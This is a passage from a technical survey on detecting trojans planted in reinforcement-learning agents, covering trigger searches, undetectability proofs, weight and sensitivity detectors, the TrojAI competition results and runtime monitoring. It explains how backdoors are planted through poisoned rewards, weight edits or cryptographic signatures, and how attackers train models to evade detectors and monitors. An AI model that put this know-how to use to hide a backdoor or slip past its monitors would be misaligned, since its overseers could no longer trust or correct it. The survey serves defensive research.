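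The speed of a failure is only weak evidence for or against a trojan. Planted failures are often sudden, but the untampered Sumo agent also toppled over, and an attacker can make a planted failure slower by accepting less damage.

Repeatability has similar limits as evidence of a trojan. The original attack on KataGo exploited a natural weakness, yet it succeeded in 97 per cent of games. An attacker can also plant a trojan that responds to its trigger only some of the time. Replaying a candidate can therefore rule out bad luck, but not a natural weakness.

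A small trigger is more suspicious than a large one, at least for images. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for inputs with d dimensions, naturally occurring perturbations have a size of about √d, while its planted ones can be as small as d^ε for a small constant ε. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, and ignoring constant factors, these sizes are 100 and 10. An attacker can avoid this sign by choosing a larger trigger or one made of ordinary objects. Size also has no obvious equivalent when the trigger is an opponent's movements.

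The hardest sign of a trojan for an attacker to remove is a difference in behaviour from clean agents. An attacker could build the trojan around a weakness that clean agents already have, but would then gain little over someone who exploits that weakness without tampering. Comparing agents fairly is difficult because a candidate trigger optimised against one agent will usually work best on that agent, even if it is clean, as the Go results illustrate. The defender should therefore run the same search separately on every agent and compare the worst failure found in each.

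Suppose a defender has n clean agents trained in the same way as the suspect. If the suspect is also clean, and there are no ties, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of showing the worst failure among all n + 1 agents. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 19 clean agents. Few buyers could afford that many. Agents trained with a different method or on different data may have different natural weaknesses.

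### What the undetectability proofs cover

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some trojans are undetectable by any practical test. In their definition, an attacker produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly alter any input to change the classifier's answer. The trojan is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. Undetectability is "black-box" if it holds against a defender who can only query the classifier, and "white-box" if it holds against one who also has the classifier's weights.

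The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest and, if so, takes over the output. Finding a trigger without the key would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction works for any classifier, but it does not hide the checking component from a defender who reads the weights.

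The white-box construction is harder to detect but applies to fewer models. It covers a network with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, in which training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling this distribution from the normal one would require solving lattice problems believed to be hard. A second version, for another simple type of network, relies on a different hardness assumption.

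These proofs concern classifiers, but a short argument extends the black-box result to policies. Running a policy in a simulator amounts to querying it once per step. Until an observation contains a valid signature, the trojaned policy and the original choose the same actions, so their episodes and returns are identical. An efficient search that found the trigger would therefore have forged a signature. For a policy with memory, the same reasoning applies to the whole history of observations. The proof therefore still holds when a black-box defender has a simulator, which is consistent with PolicyCleanse's failure on hard-coded trojans.

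The attacker must still get the signature into the agent's observations. This is feasible for an attacker who can edit pixels, but harder for one who must work through a noisy camera or an opponent's movements. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some noise. The white-box proof does not extend to typical deep reinforcement-learning policies, because their training adjusts the hidden layers too. The paper leaves open whether those trojans can be made to survive such training.

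Many published trojans enter through poisoned training data instead, and there the theory is more favourable to defenders. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who install a trojan only through the labels of training examples. If the attack succeeds, the model must have learned the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover that rule by repeating the training, so attackers cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

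This proof concerns reconstruction, not detection, and a buyer who has never seen the trigger has no labelled examples of it. The proof also excludes attackers who, like Vyas and colleagues, edit the weights directly. An attacker who changes an agent's rewards whenever the trigger appears resembles one who changes labels. But Kaneko assumes the examples come from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent's actions influence what it observes during training.

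### When the origin matters

The origin of a serious failure often matters little when deciding whether to deploy an agent. A delivery robot that reliably drives into traffic when it sees a certain poster is unsafe whether or not anyone planted the behaviour. An outsider may also find and exploit a natural weakness, as the attacks on KataGo show.

The origin of a failure matters more when the buyer chooses a remedy. If the supplier planted it, the buyer should distrust the supplier's other products and consider other suppliers. If it is natural, another supplier's agent may share it, and training against one known attack may not stop close variants. Similarly, Gleave and colleagues found in simulated contests that further training protected a victim from one opponent, but a new opponent could still beat it.

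Accusing a supplier requires stronger evidence than rejecting an agent. Suppose 10 per cent of agents are trojaned, and a search finds a reproducible collapse in 95 per cent of trojaned agents and 20 per cent of clean ones. An agent that collapses in this search has only a 35 per cent chance of being trojaned. The buyer has good reason to reject it, but the supplier is more likely than not to be innocent.

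Records of how the supplier trained the agent can provide evidence that the agent's behaviour cannot. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that let a supplier prove it ran an agreed training procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their white-box attack changes only those numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The method is better suited to a buyer who has specified the procedure than to one who relies on the supplier's expertise.

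## Judging a policy from its weights and sensitivities, without finding the trigger

A search for the trigger fails if the defender never tries the right kind of input. A defender who has the network can instead look for a trojan signature, a measurable property that differs between clean and trojaned agents even on clean inputs. The signature may be how the agent's action scores respond to small changes in its observations, or a statistic of its weights. In most methods, a detector learns from reference agents which values indicate a trojan.

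### Sensitivity to the observation

Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, look for differences in how an agent evaluates its observations when it chooses an action. Reese and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail. The defender first runs the suspect agent without a trigger and collects a set of clean observations. For each observation s, the defender then computes how much the network's outputs change when each input changes slightly:

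$$
J_{aj}(s)=\frac{\partial z_a(s)}{\partial s_j},\qquad g_j(s)=\frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial s_j}
$$

Here s_j is one input, V is the predicted return, and z_a is the logit of action a, which is the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The table of all these derivatives is the Jacobian. A LavaWorld observation describes each of its 49 squares with three numbers, so the network has 147 inputs. For an agent with three actions, each observation gives 441 derivatives of the logits and 147 of V.

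The defender adds the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), which measures how evenly the agent spreads probability across its actions. With three actions, the entropy is 1.10 if all are equally likely and 0.11 if their probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

Finally, a classifier turns the whole set into a probability that the agent is trojaned. The order of the observations carries no information, but an ordinary network would have to learn that from examples, and even ten observations can come in 3.6 million orders. Acharya and colleagues use a DeepSets network, which has roughly the form

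$$
p=g\Big(\sum_i h(x_i)\Big)
$$

where x_i holds the derivatives and entropy for observation i, and h and g are small networks. A sum is the same in any order, so the classifier doesn't have to learn this. The defender trains it on reference agents.

When a clean LavaWorld agent faces lava, some of its inputs should have a negative effect on the score for moving forward. Reese and colleagues compare a clean and a trojaned agent in the same state and find that the trojaned one lacks the negative sensitivity that should keep it out of the lava. This may be because training rewarded the agent for entering lava whenever the trigger was present, so lava alone was no longer a reliable reason to stay away.

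The detector had an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld. Without any tuning for the new environment, it reached 0.98 on a version with randomly placed lava. The trigger in the first task rescaled and shifted the numbers in the observation, while the trigger in the second was a natural-looking cross of five lava squares, so the signature doesn't depend on one form of trigger.

The signature may not be universal. Both tasks have the same goal, hazard and kind of observation, and the TrojAI organisers planted both sets of trojans by altering the rewards in much the same way. The inputs are also whole numbers that stand for things such as types of object, so a derivative describes a tiny change that the environment can't produce. Derivatives can still help tell two groups of networks apart, but they only roughly measure how an agent would react to more lava.

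### Reading the weights directly

Weight analysis doesn't run the agent. One TrojAI team summarised the weights with statistics including the mean, extremes, spread and singular values, which measure how strongly a layer's weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The team then trained a standard classifier, such as a random forest, on these statistics to separate clean models from trojaned ones.

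One of these statistics, the stable rank, is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. A matrix with singular values of 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 3. If the first value rises to 4, the stable rank falls to 1.5. A trojan that relied on one strong direction in a layer could lower that layer's stable rank in the same way.

Individual weights are harder to compare, because hidden neurons can swap places without changing what the network computes. One policy may store a pair of weights as (2, 5), while an equivalent policy stores them as (5, 2). A second team avoided this problem by using histograms of each layer's weights and eigenvalues, which don't depend on the order of the neurons.

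Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, use the individual weights anyway. They divide each block of weights by its standard deviation and measure how well each weight, on its own, separates the clean reference models from the trojaned ones. They keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 and fit a logistic regression:

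$$
p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\theta+b)}}
$$

where θ contains the selected weights of the suspect, and w and b are the parameters of the detector. The table gives the results for agents.

| Method | LavaWorld, AUC | LavaWorld, cross-entropy | Randomised, AUC | Randomised, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Histograms | 0.98 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Linear classifier | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

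Unlike the sensitivity detector, the linear classifier was trained on reference agents from the randomised task. It ranked agents from that task fairly well, but its cross-entropy of 0.69 was no better than giving every agent a 50% probability of being trojaned. It must have assigned a high probability to the wrong label for some agents, so a buyer could not rely on its probabilities.

The agents started training from random weights, unlike most of the programme's image and language models. The organisers fine-tuned those models from standard pretrained networks, so a weight in a given position tends to play a similar role in each model. For image classifiers that also started from random weights, Huster and colleagues found that sorting the weights within each block by size raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs.

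They conclude that sorting is especially important for models trained from scratch, but it did not raise the AUC for the agents. On LavaWorld the AUC was 1.00 with and without sorting, and on the randomised task it was 0.87 with sorting and 0.89 without. This may be because only hidden neurons can swap places. The inputs and actions have a fixed order, so a weight attached to "move forward" has the same role in every agent, and in a small policy such weights may be informative enough without sorting.

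The reason weights reveal trojans is poorly understood. In a set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights was no better than guessing at identifying trojaned models, although Huster and colleagues note that one might expect such a model to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest that used the size of the weights in each block separately was right 64 per cent of the time, so the weights did contain some information. But until this signal is explained, it may reflect how one organisation trains its models rather than trojans in general.

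### The supply of reference agents

The linear classifier generally needs about 50 reference models with the same architecture as the suspect. For the two lava tasks, Huster and colleagues had sets of 238 and 222 agents, each split between two architectures. Kiourti and colleagues used 80 million training states for one Atari game. If each reference model needed that many, 50 models would need 4 billion. Vyas and colleagues call Acharya and colleagues' method impractical because of its training overhead.

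However, the defender only has to do this training once per task and can then inspect many suspect models quickly. In the digit-recognition experiment of *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), training 4,096 small reference classifiers and the detector took about 14 hours, and each inspection then took under 3 milliseconds. The weight-statistics detector processed all the LavaWorld models in about ten minutes. An online repository or a certification body that checks many agents for the same task could justify the training more easily than a single buyer.

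A defender who used only clean reference models would not have to guess how attackers plant trojans. The 2019 paper tried this on classifiers, and the AUC ranged from no better than chance to almost 1, depending on the task.

Some trojan signatures can be detected without reference models. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) compares the last-layer weights for each label within one classifier, because the weights for the attacker's target label tend to be unusually large. For a policy, this would work only if the trojan had a single target action and the policy had enough actions for one to stand out. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary trojans in two small language models, without reference models or data. That method ranks the entries of a fixed vocabulary, which an agent that sees pixels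 or joint positions doesn't have.

Recent defences for policies avoid reference agents by learning from the suspect agent's own clean episodes. *TMT* (2026) does this for robots that follow language instructions, and Yu and colleagues also compare an agent with its clean runs. Both methods raise alarms while the agent is in use and do not determine beforehand whether it has a trojan.

### When the suspect differs from the reference agents

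A detector can learn any difference between the clean and trojaned models it trains on, including one that disappears in a new setting. In a TrojAI object-detection task where the test models came from a different distribution and had different triggers, the linear classifier's AUC fell to 0.52. The only competing method that exceeded 0.8 used trigger inversion.

Smaller differences hurt detection less. When Huster and colleagues trained the detector on clothing-image classifiers with one type of trigger and tested it on classifiers with another type, its AUC with sorting was between 0.83 and 1.00. The 2019 detector uses a classifier's outputs instead of its weights, so it can also be applied to unfamiliar architectures. Its AUC was 0.81 to 0.90 on six architectures that were not among its reference models.

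The transfer between the two lava tasks is encouraging, but a real supplier's agent could differ in much more than the layout of its environment. It might have been trained with a different algorithm or reward function, or for much longer. The detector could then flag a clean agent because it is unusual. A dishonest supplier could also plant the trojan by imitation, as in *BACKDOORL*, or by editing the weights, and either method might leave a different signature from the altered rewards used in TrojAI.

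### Whether a trojan shows on clean inputs

A sensitivity describes only how the network behaves close to one observation. Let L be 1 when lava is directly ahead and 0 otherwise, and let T be the strength of the trigger, from 0 to 1. Suppose a clean agent's score for moving forward is 2 − 5L, and two trojaned agents have the scores

$$
z_1=2-5L+6LT,\qquad z_2=2-5L+12L\max(0,\,T-0.5)
$$

When lava is ahead, both trojaned agents score −3 without the trigger and 3 with it at full strength. But at T = 0, z₁ has a sensitivity of 6 to the trigger, while z₂ has a sensitivity of 0. A defender could therefore notice the first trojan without showing the agent a trigger, but the second agent has the same sensitivities as a clean one. The method works only if training makes the agent sensitive to the trigger on ordinary observations, which happened in the TrojAI agents but need not happen in others.

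The trojans that Vyas and colleagues added by editing weights are designed to stay inactive on clean inputs. In three of six Atari games, the edited agents kept all their clean performance, and in the others they kept 85 to 94 per cent. Weight statistics might detect such a trojan where sensitivities cannot, because the edited weights are present even when the trojan is inactive.

Trojans may be harder to detect this way in large networks. Reese and colleagues and Huster and colleagues both suggest that a network with more capacity than its task requires can absorb a trojan with little visible change. The evidence from agents is mixed. In a simulated driving task with 80 agents, eight detectors from several teams judged shallower networks correctly 95 per cent of the time and deeper ones 84 per cent, which fits this explanation. But they judged wide networks correctly 94 per cent of the time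 and narrow ones only 85 per cent, the opposite of what we would expect if extra capacity helped to hide trojans.

The same detectors were right 94 per cent of the time for agents that succeeded in fewer than 98.5 per cent of episodes, and 84 per cent of the time for more successful agents. They may therefore have been partly detecting imperfect training, which a careful attacker could reduce.

### Attackers who know the detector

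An attacker who has a copy of the detector can train a trojaned model to pass it. In the 2019 classifier experiments, attackers who added the detector's output to their training objective always escaped detection, with almost no loss of accuracy or trigger success. In *Game of Trojans* (2024), the attacker and a detector that examines a model's outputs adapt to each other in turn, and the attacker still evades detection. The sensitivity detector for agents is also a neural network that an attacker could train against.

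The defender can keep the detector secret or make it unpredictable. In the 2019 paper, the defender sets some of the detector's parameters to random values at test time, so the attacker can't know exactly what to evade. Across nine tests, the AUC was 0.84 to 1.00 against ordinary attackers and 0.76 to 0.97 against attackers who adapted to the detector.

Some signatures are harder to evade without weakening the attack. Attackers who hid the large last-layer weights described in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* got a less accurate classifier, a weaker trigger and a new irregularity in the same layer. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when the attacker keeps a clean model's last layer fixed and plants the trojan in the earlier layers. This may be because these signatures lie in weights the trojan would otherwise use, whereas the 2019 detector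 only checks a model's answers to ten queries, which an attacker can change while leaving the trojan intact.

How a detector combines its evidence also matters. Khilar tested eight language models trained to hide their triggers from the weight scan. The trigger no longer ranked first overall, but in every model it still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned. A defender who looks only at the highest overall score would miss it. Checking each place separately could find it, but would also increase the chance of a false alarm on a clean model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which inspects small add-on modules for language models, still assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt and leaves robustness to adaptive attackers as an open problem.

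## What the TrojAI competition found on trojaned agents

Much of the evidence for detectors that use an agent's weights or sensitivities comes from a single competition in the TrojAI programme. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020 and paid university and company researchers to build detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, worked with other laboratories to train the models and run the tests.

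### How the competition worked

Each round covered one task, and the organisers divided its models into three sets. They published the training set, with labels showing which models were trojaned. They withheld the test set, which they used to score detectors, and usually a holdout set, which they used to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set. Teams uploaded their detectors as self-contained programs. NIST ran these on a machine with no internet access and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours.

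According to Reese and colleagues, keeping the test models secret also stopped contestants from solving the problem by inspecting the models by hand. The results therefore measure automatic screening, but a buyer with one suspect policy could combine a detector with weeks of manual study.

The organisers trained 19,264 models across all rounds, including 1,912 reinforcement-learning agents. They scored early rounds by cross-entropy, with a target of 0.345, about half the score for guessing. A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of 71 per cent every time would just reach the target.

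Reese and colleagues used different criteria to select detectors for a later study of which trojans were hard to detect. A detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.5, an AUC of at least 0.85, and results for more than half of the models. The cross-entropy condition is fairly lenient, since a detector can meet it by giving the correct answer a probability of 61 per cent every time. Most of the published scores for agents come from this study.

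### The four agent tasks

| Round | Trigger | Training agents | Test agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | Rescaled and shifted observation values | 238 | 238 |
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | A cross of five lava squares | 222 | 296 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | A pattern of wall colours | 48 | 48 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | Bystanders moving in formation | 80 | 80 |

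The LavaWorld trigger cannot occur in the game itself, but from the second round on the organisers used in-distribution triggers.

In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room with an object, such as a key, and walks down a corridor that ends in a T-junction. One branch leads to a matching object and the other to a different one, and the agent has to choose the match. The first object isn't visible from the junction, so the agent needs a recurrent network to remember it. Each wall square has a random colour, and a particular pattern of colours is the trigger that makes the agent go to the wrong object. The pattern is out of sight by the time the agent approaches either object, so the agent has to remember the trigger too.

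The organisers thought the recurrent network might make trojans harder to find, but the task needs very little memory. Other researchers have criticised the task as a poor benchmark for agents with memory because the agent has to update its memory only once, and Reese and colleagues accept this criticism.

The Safety Gymnasium agent is a small simulated car that has to reach a green target without hitting a red obstacle. It uses continuous actions to control its left and right wheels separately. A simulated lidar gives it the direction and distance of the target, the obstacle and several bystanders. The bystanders normally wander at random, but when they flank the car or follow it in a set formation, the trojaned agent heads for the obstacle instead of the target. This is the closest the competition came to an opponent-action trigger, although the bystanders never block the car or compete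 with it.

The organisers planted the trojans in all four rounds by changing the agent's rewards when the trigger was present. They knew of published attacks that were stealthier or needed less tampering, but they kept to this basic method. The competition tested detectors on various triggers but only one kind of attack.

### The scores

The table gives the average AUC and then the average cross-entropy of each team's detectors that met the threshold, with the number of those detectors in brackets. A dash means the team had no such detector in that round.

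| Team | Randomized LavaWorld | Colorful Memory | Safety Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta | 0.999 / 0.448 (6) | – | – |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | 0.999 / 0.128 (5) | 0.981 / 0.158 (1) | 0.983 / 0.170 (1) |
| Perspecta-IUB | – | 0.923 / 0.453 (7) | 0.999 / 0.120 (1) |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 0.979 / 0.261 (4) | 0.955 / 0.269 (1) | 0.960 / 0.266 (1) |
| TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU | 0.975 / 0.324 (3) | 0.950 / 0.335 (1) | 0.932 / 0.360 (5) |
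| PL-GIFT | 0.961 / 0.356 (1) | 0.964 / 0.387 (7) | – |
| All | 0.989 / 0.300 (19) | 0.947 / 0.391 (17) | 0.950 / 0.294 (8) |

The study did not cover the first LavaWorld round, where several detectors had an AUC of at least 0.98 and the best were at or close to 1.

These averages include only detectors with an AUC of at least 0.85, so they don't show how a typical detector performed. Reese and colleagues do not say how many submissions failed. Detectors also had to stay within a cross-entropy limit, which would have excluded the linear weight classifier of Huster and colleagues on Randomized LavaWorld. In a malware round in August 2024, no detector met the threshold. The analysts lowered the AUC requirement to 0.7 and raised the cross-entropy limit to 0.75, and the five detectors that then qualified had an average AUC of 0.721. The agent detectors did far better, so the best methods do work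 on these agents.

The averages also give each submission equal weight, regardless of team. One team submitted the five weakest of the eight Safety Gymnasium detectors. Giving each team equal weight instead raises the average from 0.950 to 0.969.

The AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.947 after Randomized LavaWorld, but this doesn't show that memory and continuous actions made trojans harder to detect. The drop could be chance, because with 48 test agents, half of them trojaned, an AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03. Adding more detectors barely reduces this error, because they are all tested on the same agents. Teams also had far fewer training agents in the later rounds, which could explain a real drop just as well. One detector still reached an AUC of 0.999 on the car with continuous actions.

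Raising a detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.99 can substantially reduce the number of trojaned agents a buyer misses. Suppose the detector's scores for clean and trojaned agents follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the buyer accepts a 5 per cent false alarm rate. A detector with an AUC of 0.989 then finds 94 per cent of trojaned agents, while one with an AUC of 0.95 finds 75 per cent.

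On Randomized LavaWorld, the detectors from Perspecta and Perspecta-PurdueRutgers both ranked the agents almost perfectly, but Perspecta's probabilities were much less reliable, with a cross-entropy more than three times as high.

### Which agents were harder to judge

To find out what caused mistakes, Reese and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each detector's results. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about an agent's properties, such as whether its network is deep, to predict whether the detector will judge the agent correctly. They then measured how much each property contributed to the predictions.

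On Randomized LavaWorld the trees had an F1 of only 0.53, so Reese and colleagues drew no conclusions. Perhaps the detectors made too few mistakes for a pattern to emerge. Reese and colleagues were relatively confident in the trees for Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium, which scored 0.97 and 1.00. These scores are less reassuring than they look, because they were calculated on the same 80 agents used to build the trees, and a tree with no depth limit, like these, can memorise that many agents.

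The next table gives the share of correct verdicts, with the number of agents in brackets. These shares come from simple counts and don't depend on how good the trees are.

| Task | Harder group | Correct | Easier group | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful Memory | Clean reward of 0.915 or more (40) | 85% | Lower reward (8) | 95% |
| Colorful Memory | Small value network (24) | 82% | Other value network (24) | 92% |
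| Safety Gymnasium | Success rate of 98.5% or more (37) | 84% | Lower success rate (43) | 94% |
| Safety Gymnasium | Deeper network (40) | 84% | Shallower network (40) | 95% |
| Safety Gymnasium | Narrow network (40) | 85% | Wide network (40) | 94% |
| Safety Gymnasium | Second bystander's offset of 200.6 or more (34) | 82% | Smaller offset (46) | 95% |

The offset sets where the second bystander stands relative to the car, so some formations seem to leave a fainter trace than others. In Colorful Memory, the size of the value network made a difference, but the size of the policy's hidden layers did not. Reese and colleagues do not explain this.

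They also report that detectors did slightly worse (85 against 89 per cent) on Colorful Memory agents with a higher attack success rate, and on those with a higher reward when the trigger was present. Both comparisons split the 48 agents in half and give identical results, so they are probably the same finding.

All these differences are less certain than the published margins of error suggest. The margin of 4 percentage points for the deeper networks is what you get if you treat all 320 verdicts as independent, but they come from eight detectors judging the same 40 agents. If the detectors all made the same mistakes, there would in effect be only 40 verdicts, and the margin would be about 11 points. The true margin is somewhere between these two figures. If it is close to 11 points, a ten-point gap between deep and shallow networks could be due to chance.

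The finding that better agents are harder to judge is more credible because it appears in two different tasks, although only eight Colorful Memory agents were in the low-reward group. In an image-classification round in February 2021, by contrast, the detectors had more trouble with the less accurate models, so suppliers can't rely on good performance to hide a trojan, nor can buyers treat it as a warning.

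For one trigger pattern of nine wall colours in Colorful Memory, only five of 17 verdicts (29 per cent) were correct. Three other patterns, also with 17 verdicts each, had rates between 53 and 59 per cent. Exactly 17 detectors qualified in this round, so each pattern almost certainly belongs to a single agent that each detector judged once.

Detectors were right about 87 per cent of the time overall, so this many errors on one agent are unlikely to be due to chance. But the cause could be anything unusual about that agent, including its random initial weights. The organisers would have had to train several agents with the same pattern to show that the pattern was responsible.

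In a broader comparison, detectors correctly judged 77 per cent of the 16 agents with no "end trigger pattern" on record and 92 per cent of the others. Reese and colleagues do not explain the category. If it includes clean agents, some of the errors were false alarms rather than missed trojans.

### Better scores without better detection

A team can improve its cross-entropy without improving its detector. The clearest example comes from a round on classifiers that recognise malware in PDF files. One team's detector output only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy in the round, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. Another submission by the same team used a wider range of probabilities and had the highest AUC in the round, 0.992, but a worse cross-entropy of 0.244.

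The two-answer detector's scores fit a simple explanation. Suppose that half of the 120 test models were trojaned, and that the detector answered 0.92 for all 60 of them and for 5 of the 60 clean ones. A correct answer of 0.92 has a penalty of 0.083, a wrong one has a penalty of 2.53, and a correct answer of 0 has none. The average is then

$$
\frac{60\times 0.083+5\times 2.53}{120}\approx 0.147
$$

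and the AUC is 0.958, both as published. By never going above 0.92, the team kept the cost of its five false alarms low. Had it answered 0.999 instead, the cross-entropy would have been about 0.29.

In an image round, another team reduced its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 between its 30th and 44th submissions, while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. Most of that effort went into adjusting the reported probabilities. Calibration helps a buyer judge how likely a policy is to be trojaned, but teams calibrated their detectors for test sets where about half the models were trojaned. The same probabilities would be far too high in a market where trojans are rare.

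### Why the scores do not transfer to one unknown policy

Teams could train their detectors on reference agents made in the same way as the test agents, but a buyer seldom has such reference agents. The organisers tried to make this condition more realistic in the second agent round. Majurski (2023) announced in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* that teams would start with a single example model and receive more once scores stopped improving. The leaderboard recorded which release of the training data was available for each submission.

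The published averages don't separate these stages, so they don't show how well a detector did with one example rather than the full training set of 222 agents. The one-example result would matter most to a buyer.

Detectors can also overfit their training models. In the image round of February 2021, the second to fourth submissions from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training models and poorly on both withheld sets. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the withheld ones, and met the target. Reese and colleagues found no sign that several teams they checked in that round had tuned their detectors to the test set, since the teams' test scores were not significantly better than their holdout scores. They report no such check for the agent rounds, where a test set of 48 agents would make lucky scores more common.

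A detector that works on new models from its own round may still fail on models from another round. Reese and colleagues ran the detectors from three image-classification rounds on one another's models. One team's detectors did well on the round they were built for and poorly on the rounds before and after it. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers improved over time, and some of its detectors from the last round also worked well on the first and reasonably well on the second. All three rounds had the same basic task, so transferring a detector between them is easier than transferring one from a lava grid to a supplier's warehouse robot.

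The evidence from agents is limited to the two lava tasks, where Acharya and colleagues' sensitivity detector transferred well. The Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium agents differ in their inputs, actions and network types, so a detector that needs weights in fixed positions could not run on both.

The agents were simple. They acted in small grids or an open space with a handful of objects, and plain fully connected networks were enough for both lava tasks. The files averaged about 0.3 megabytes per agent for LavaWorld and about 1 megabyte for Safety Gymnasium. The Randomized LavaWorld files were much larger, at about 69 megabytes, but detectors still did very well on them, so size alone did not prevent detection in a simple task. No round used an agent that sees through a camera or controls a body with many joints.

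The organisers also left out agents that were not accurate enough for release. These and some surplus agents made up the 985 left over from the last three rounds. The test sets therefore contained fewer of the mediocre agents that an honest supplier might sell and a detector might wrongly flag as trojaned.

### The data after the competition

Reese and colleagues write that the programme engaged outside researchers less than they had hoped, although its datasets helped people around the world develop new methods. The agent detectors they describe in detail came mainly from the contracted teams. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists no round after December 2024.

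NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* offers the LavaWorld holdout agents, which the organisers once kept secret, and NIST has also released the Safety Gymnasium holdout set. Researchers can now compare new detectors with old ones on the same agents, but these sets can no longer provide a blind test. A more informative experiment would train a detector on the published agents and test it on new ones trojaned by imitation or by editing the weights. The tasks and clean agents could stay the same, so a drop in the score would show how much the detector depends on the organisers' way of planting a trojan.

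## Raising an alarm during an episode

A trojaned policy can pass every check before deployment, so a buyer may also want to monitor it in use. Runtime detection means scoring the agent's behaviour while it acts and raising an alarm when a trojan seems to be active. The defender doesn't have to search for the trigger, because the attacker has to present it to activate the trojan. However, the detector has to work quickly, using data from only part of the episode.

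### Steps, episodes and policies

A detector can evaluate a single step, an episode or a policy. Suppose a trojaned LavaWorld agent completes 99 normal episodes and walks into the lava at step 12 of the hundredth. A policy-level detector should flag the agent, an episode-level detector should flag only the hundredth episode, and a step-level detector should flag only the last few steps before the lava.

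The detector can use the agent's observations, its hidden activations (the outputs of the network's internal neurons), its actions or its value estimates. Observations and activations exist before the agent acts, but reading activations requires access to the network. The detector can also score an action before the agent carries it out, if the system can briefly delay it. Value estimates require the value network, which the supplier may withhold. Some methods combine several signals. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) describes one that measures uncertainty about the state, the policy and the value function, and switches to a safe policy when the agent's decisions no longer seem reasonable.

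### Unusual activity inside the network

An in-distribution trigger can look ordinary on the screen and still have an unusual effect on the network. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, used a missing tile in Breakout as a trigger and found that an existing sanitisation method failed to remove it. They then tested detecting triggers from hidden activations, using Ashcraft and Karra's version of LavaWorld rather than Breakout, with a cross of lava squares as the trigger.

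The researchers trained a clean agent and a trojaned one, and both succeeded in about 95 per cent of episodes when the trigger was absent. They recorded the activations of 256 neurons in 3,682 samples with the goal in view and 3,219 with the trigger in view. For each neuron, they compared the two sets with a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. Some neurons' activations differed between the two sets at the 5 per cent significance level.

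This is weak evidence of a trojan. About 13 of 256 neurons would pass such a test by chance, and samples from the same episode are not independent. A clean agent's neurons should also respond differently to lava and to a goal, so the difference may not come from the planted behaviour.

The detector instead compares activations with those seen in normal play. Vyas and colleagues recorded 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without the trigger and set limits for each neuron, for example at the 2nd and 98th percentiles. The detector counts the activations outside these limits and flags the episode if the count is too high. It has to tolerate some, because with those percentiles each neuron falls outside its limits 4 per cent of the time even in clean play, or about two or three of the 64 neurons at each step.

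The best version detected 92 per cent of triggered episodes with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, for an F1 of 0.94. Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of limits with 80 thresholds each and picked the best using triggered episodes, which a real defender wouldn't have. The choice may not matter much, since most of the nine pairs had an AUC above 0.95. At the best version's rates, if only one episode in 1,000 were triggered, about 3 per cent of the alarms would be real.

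Each triggered episode supplied only about three samples with the trigger in view, which suggests that the agent reaches the lava about three steps after the trigger appears. Vyas and colleagues judged whole episodes, so their detection rate doesn't show how often the alarm would come in time.

### A score for every step

PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang, scores each step without access to the network's weights or activations. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A kernel, k(x, x′), measures the similarity of two inputs. The posterior variance, which is the model's uncertainty after taking the examples into account, tends to increase with distance from the examples.

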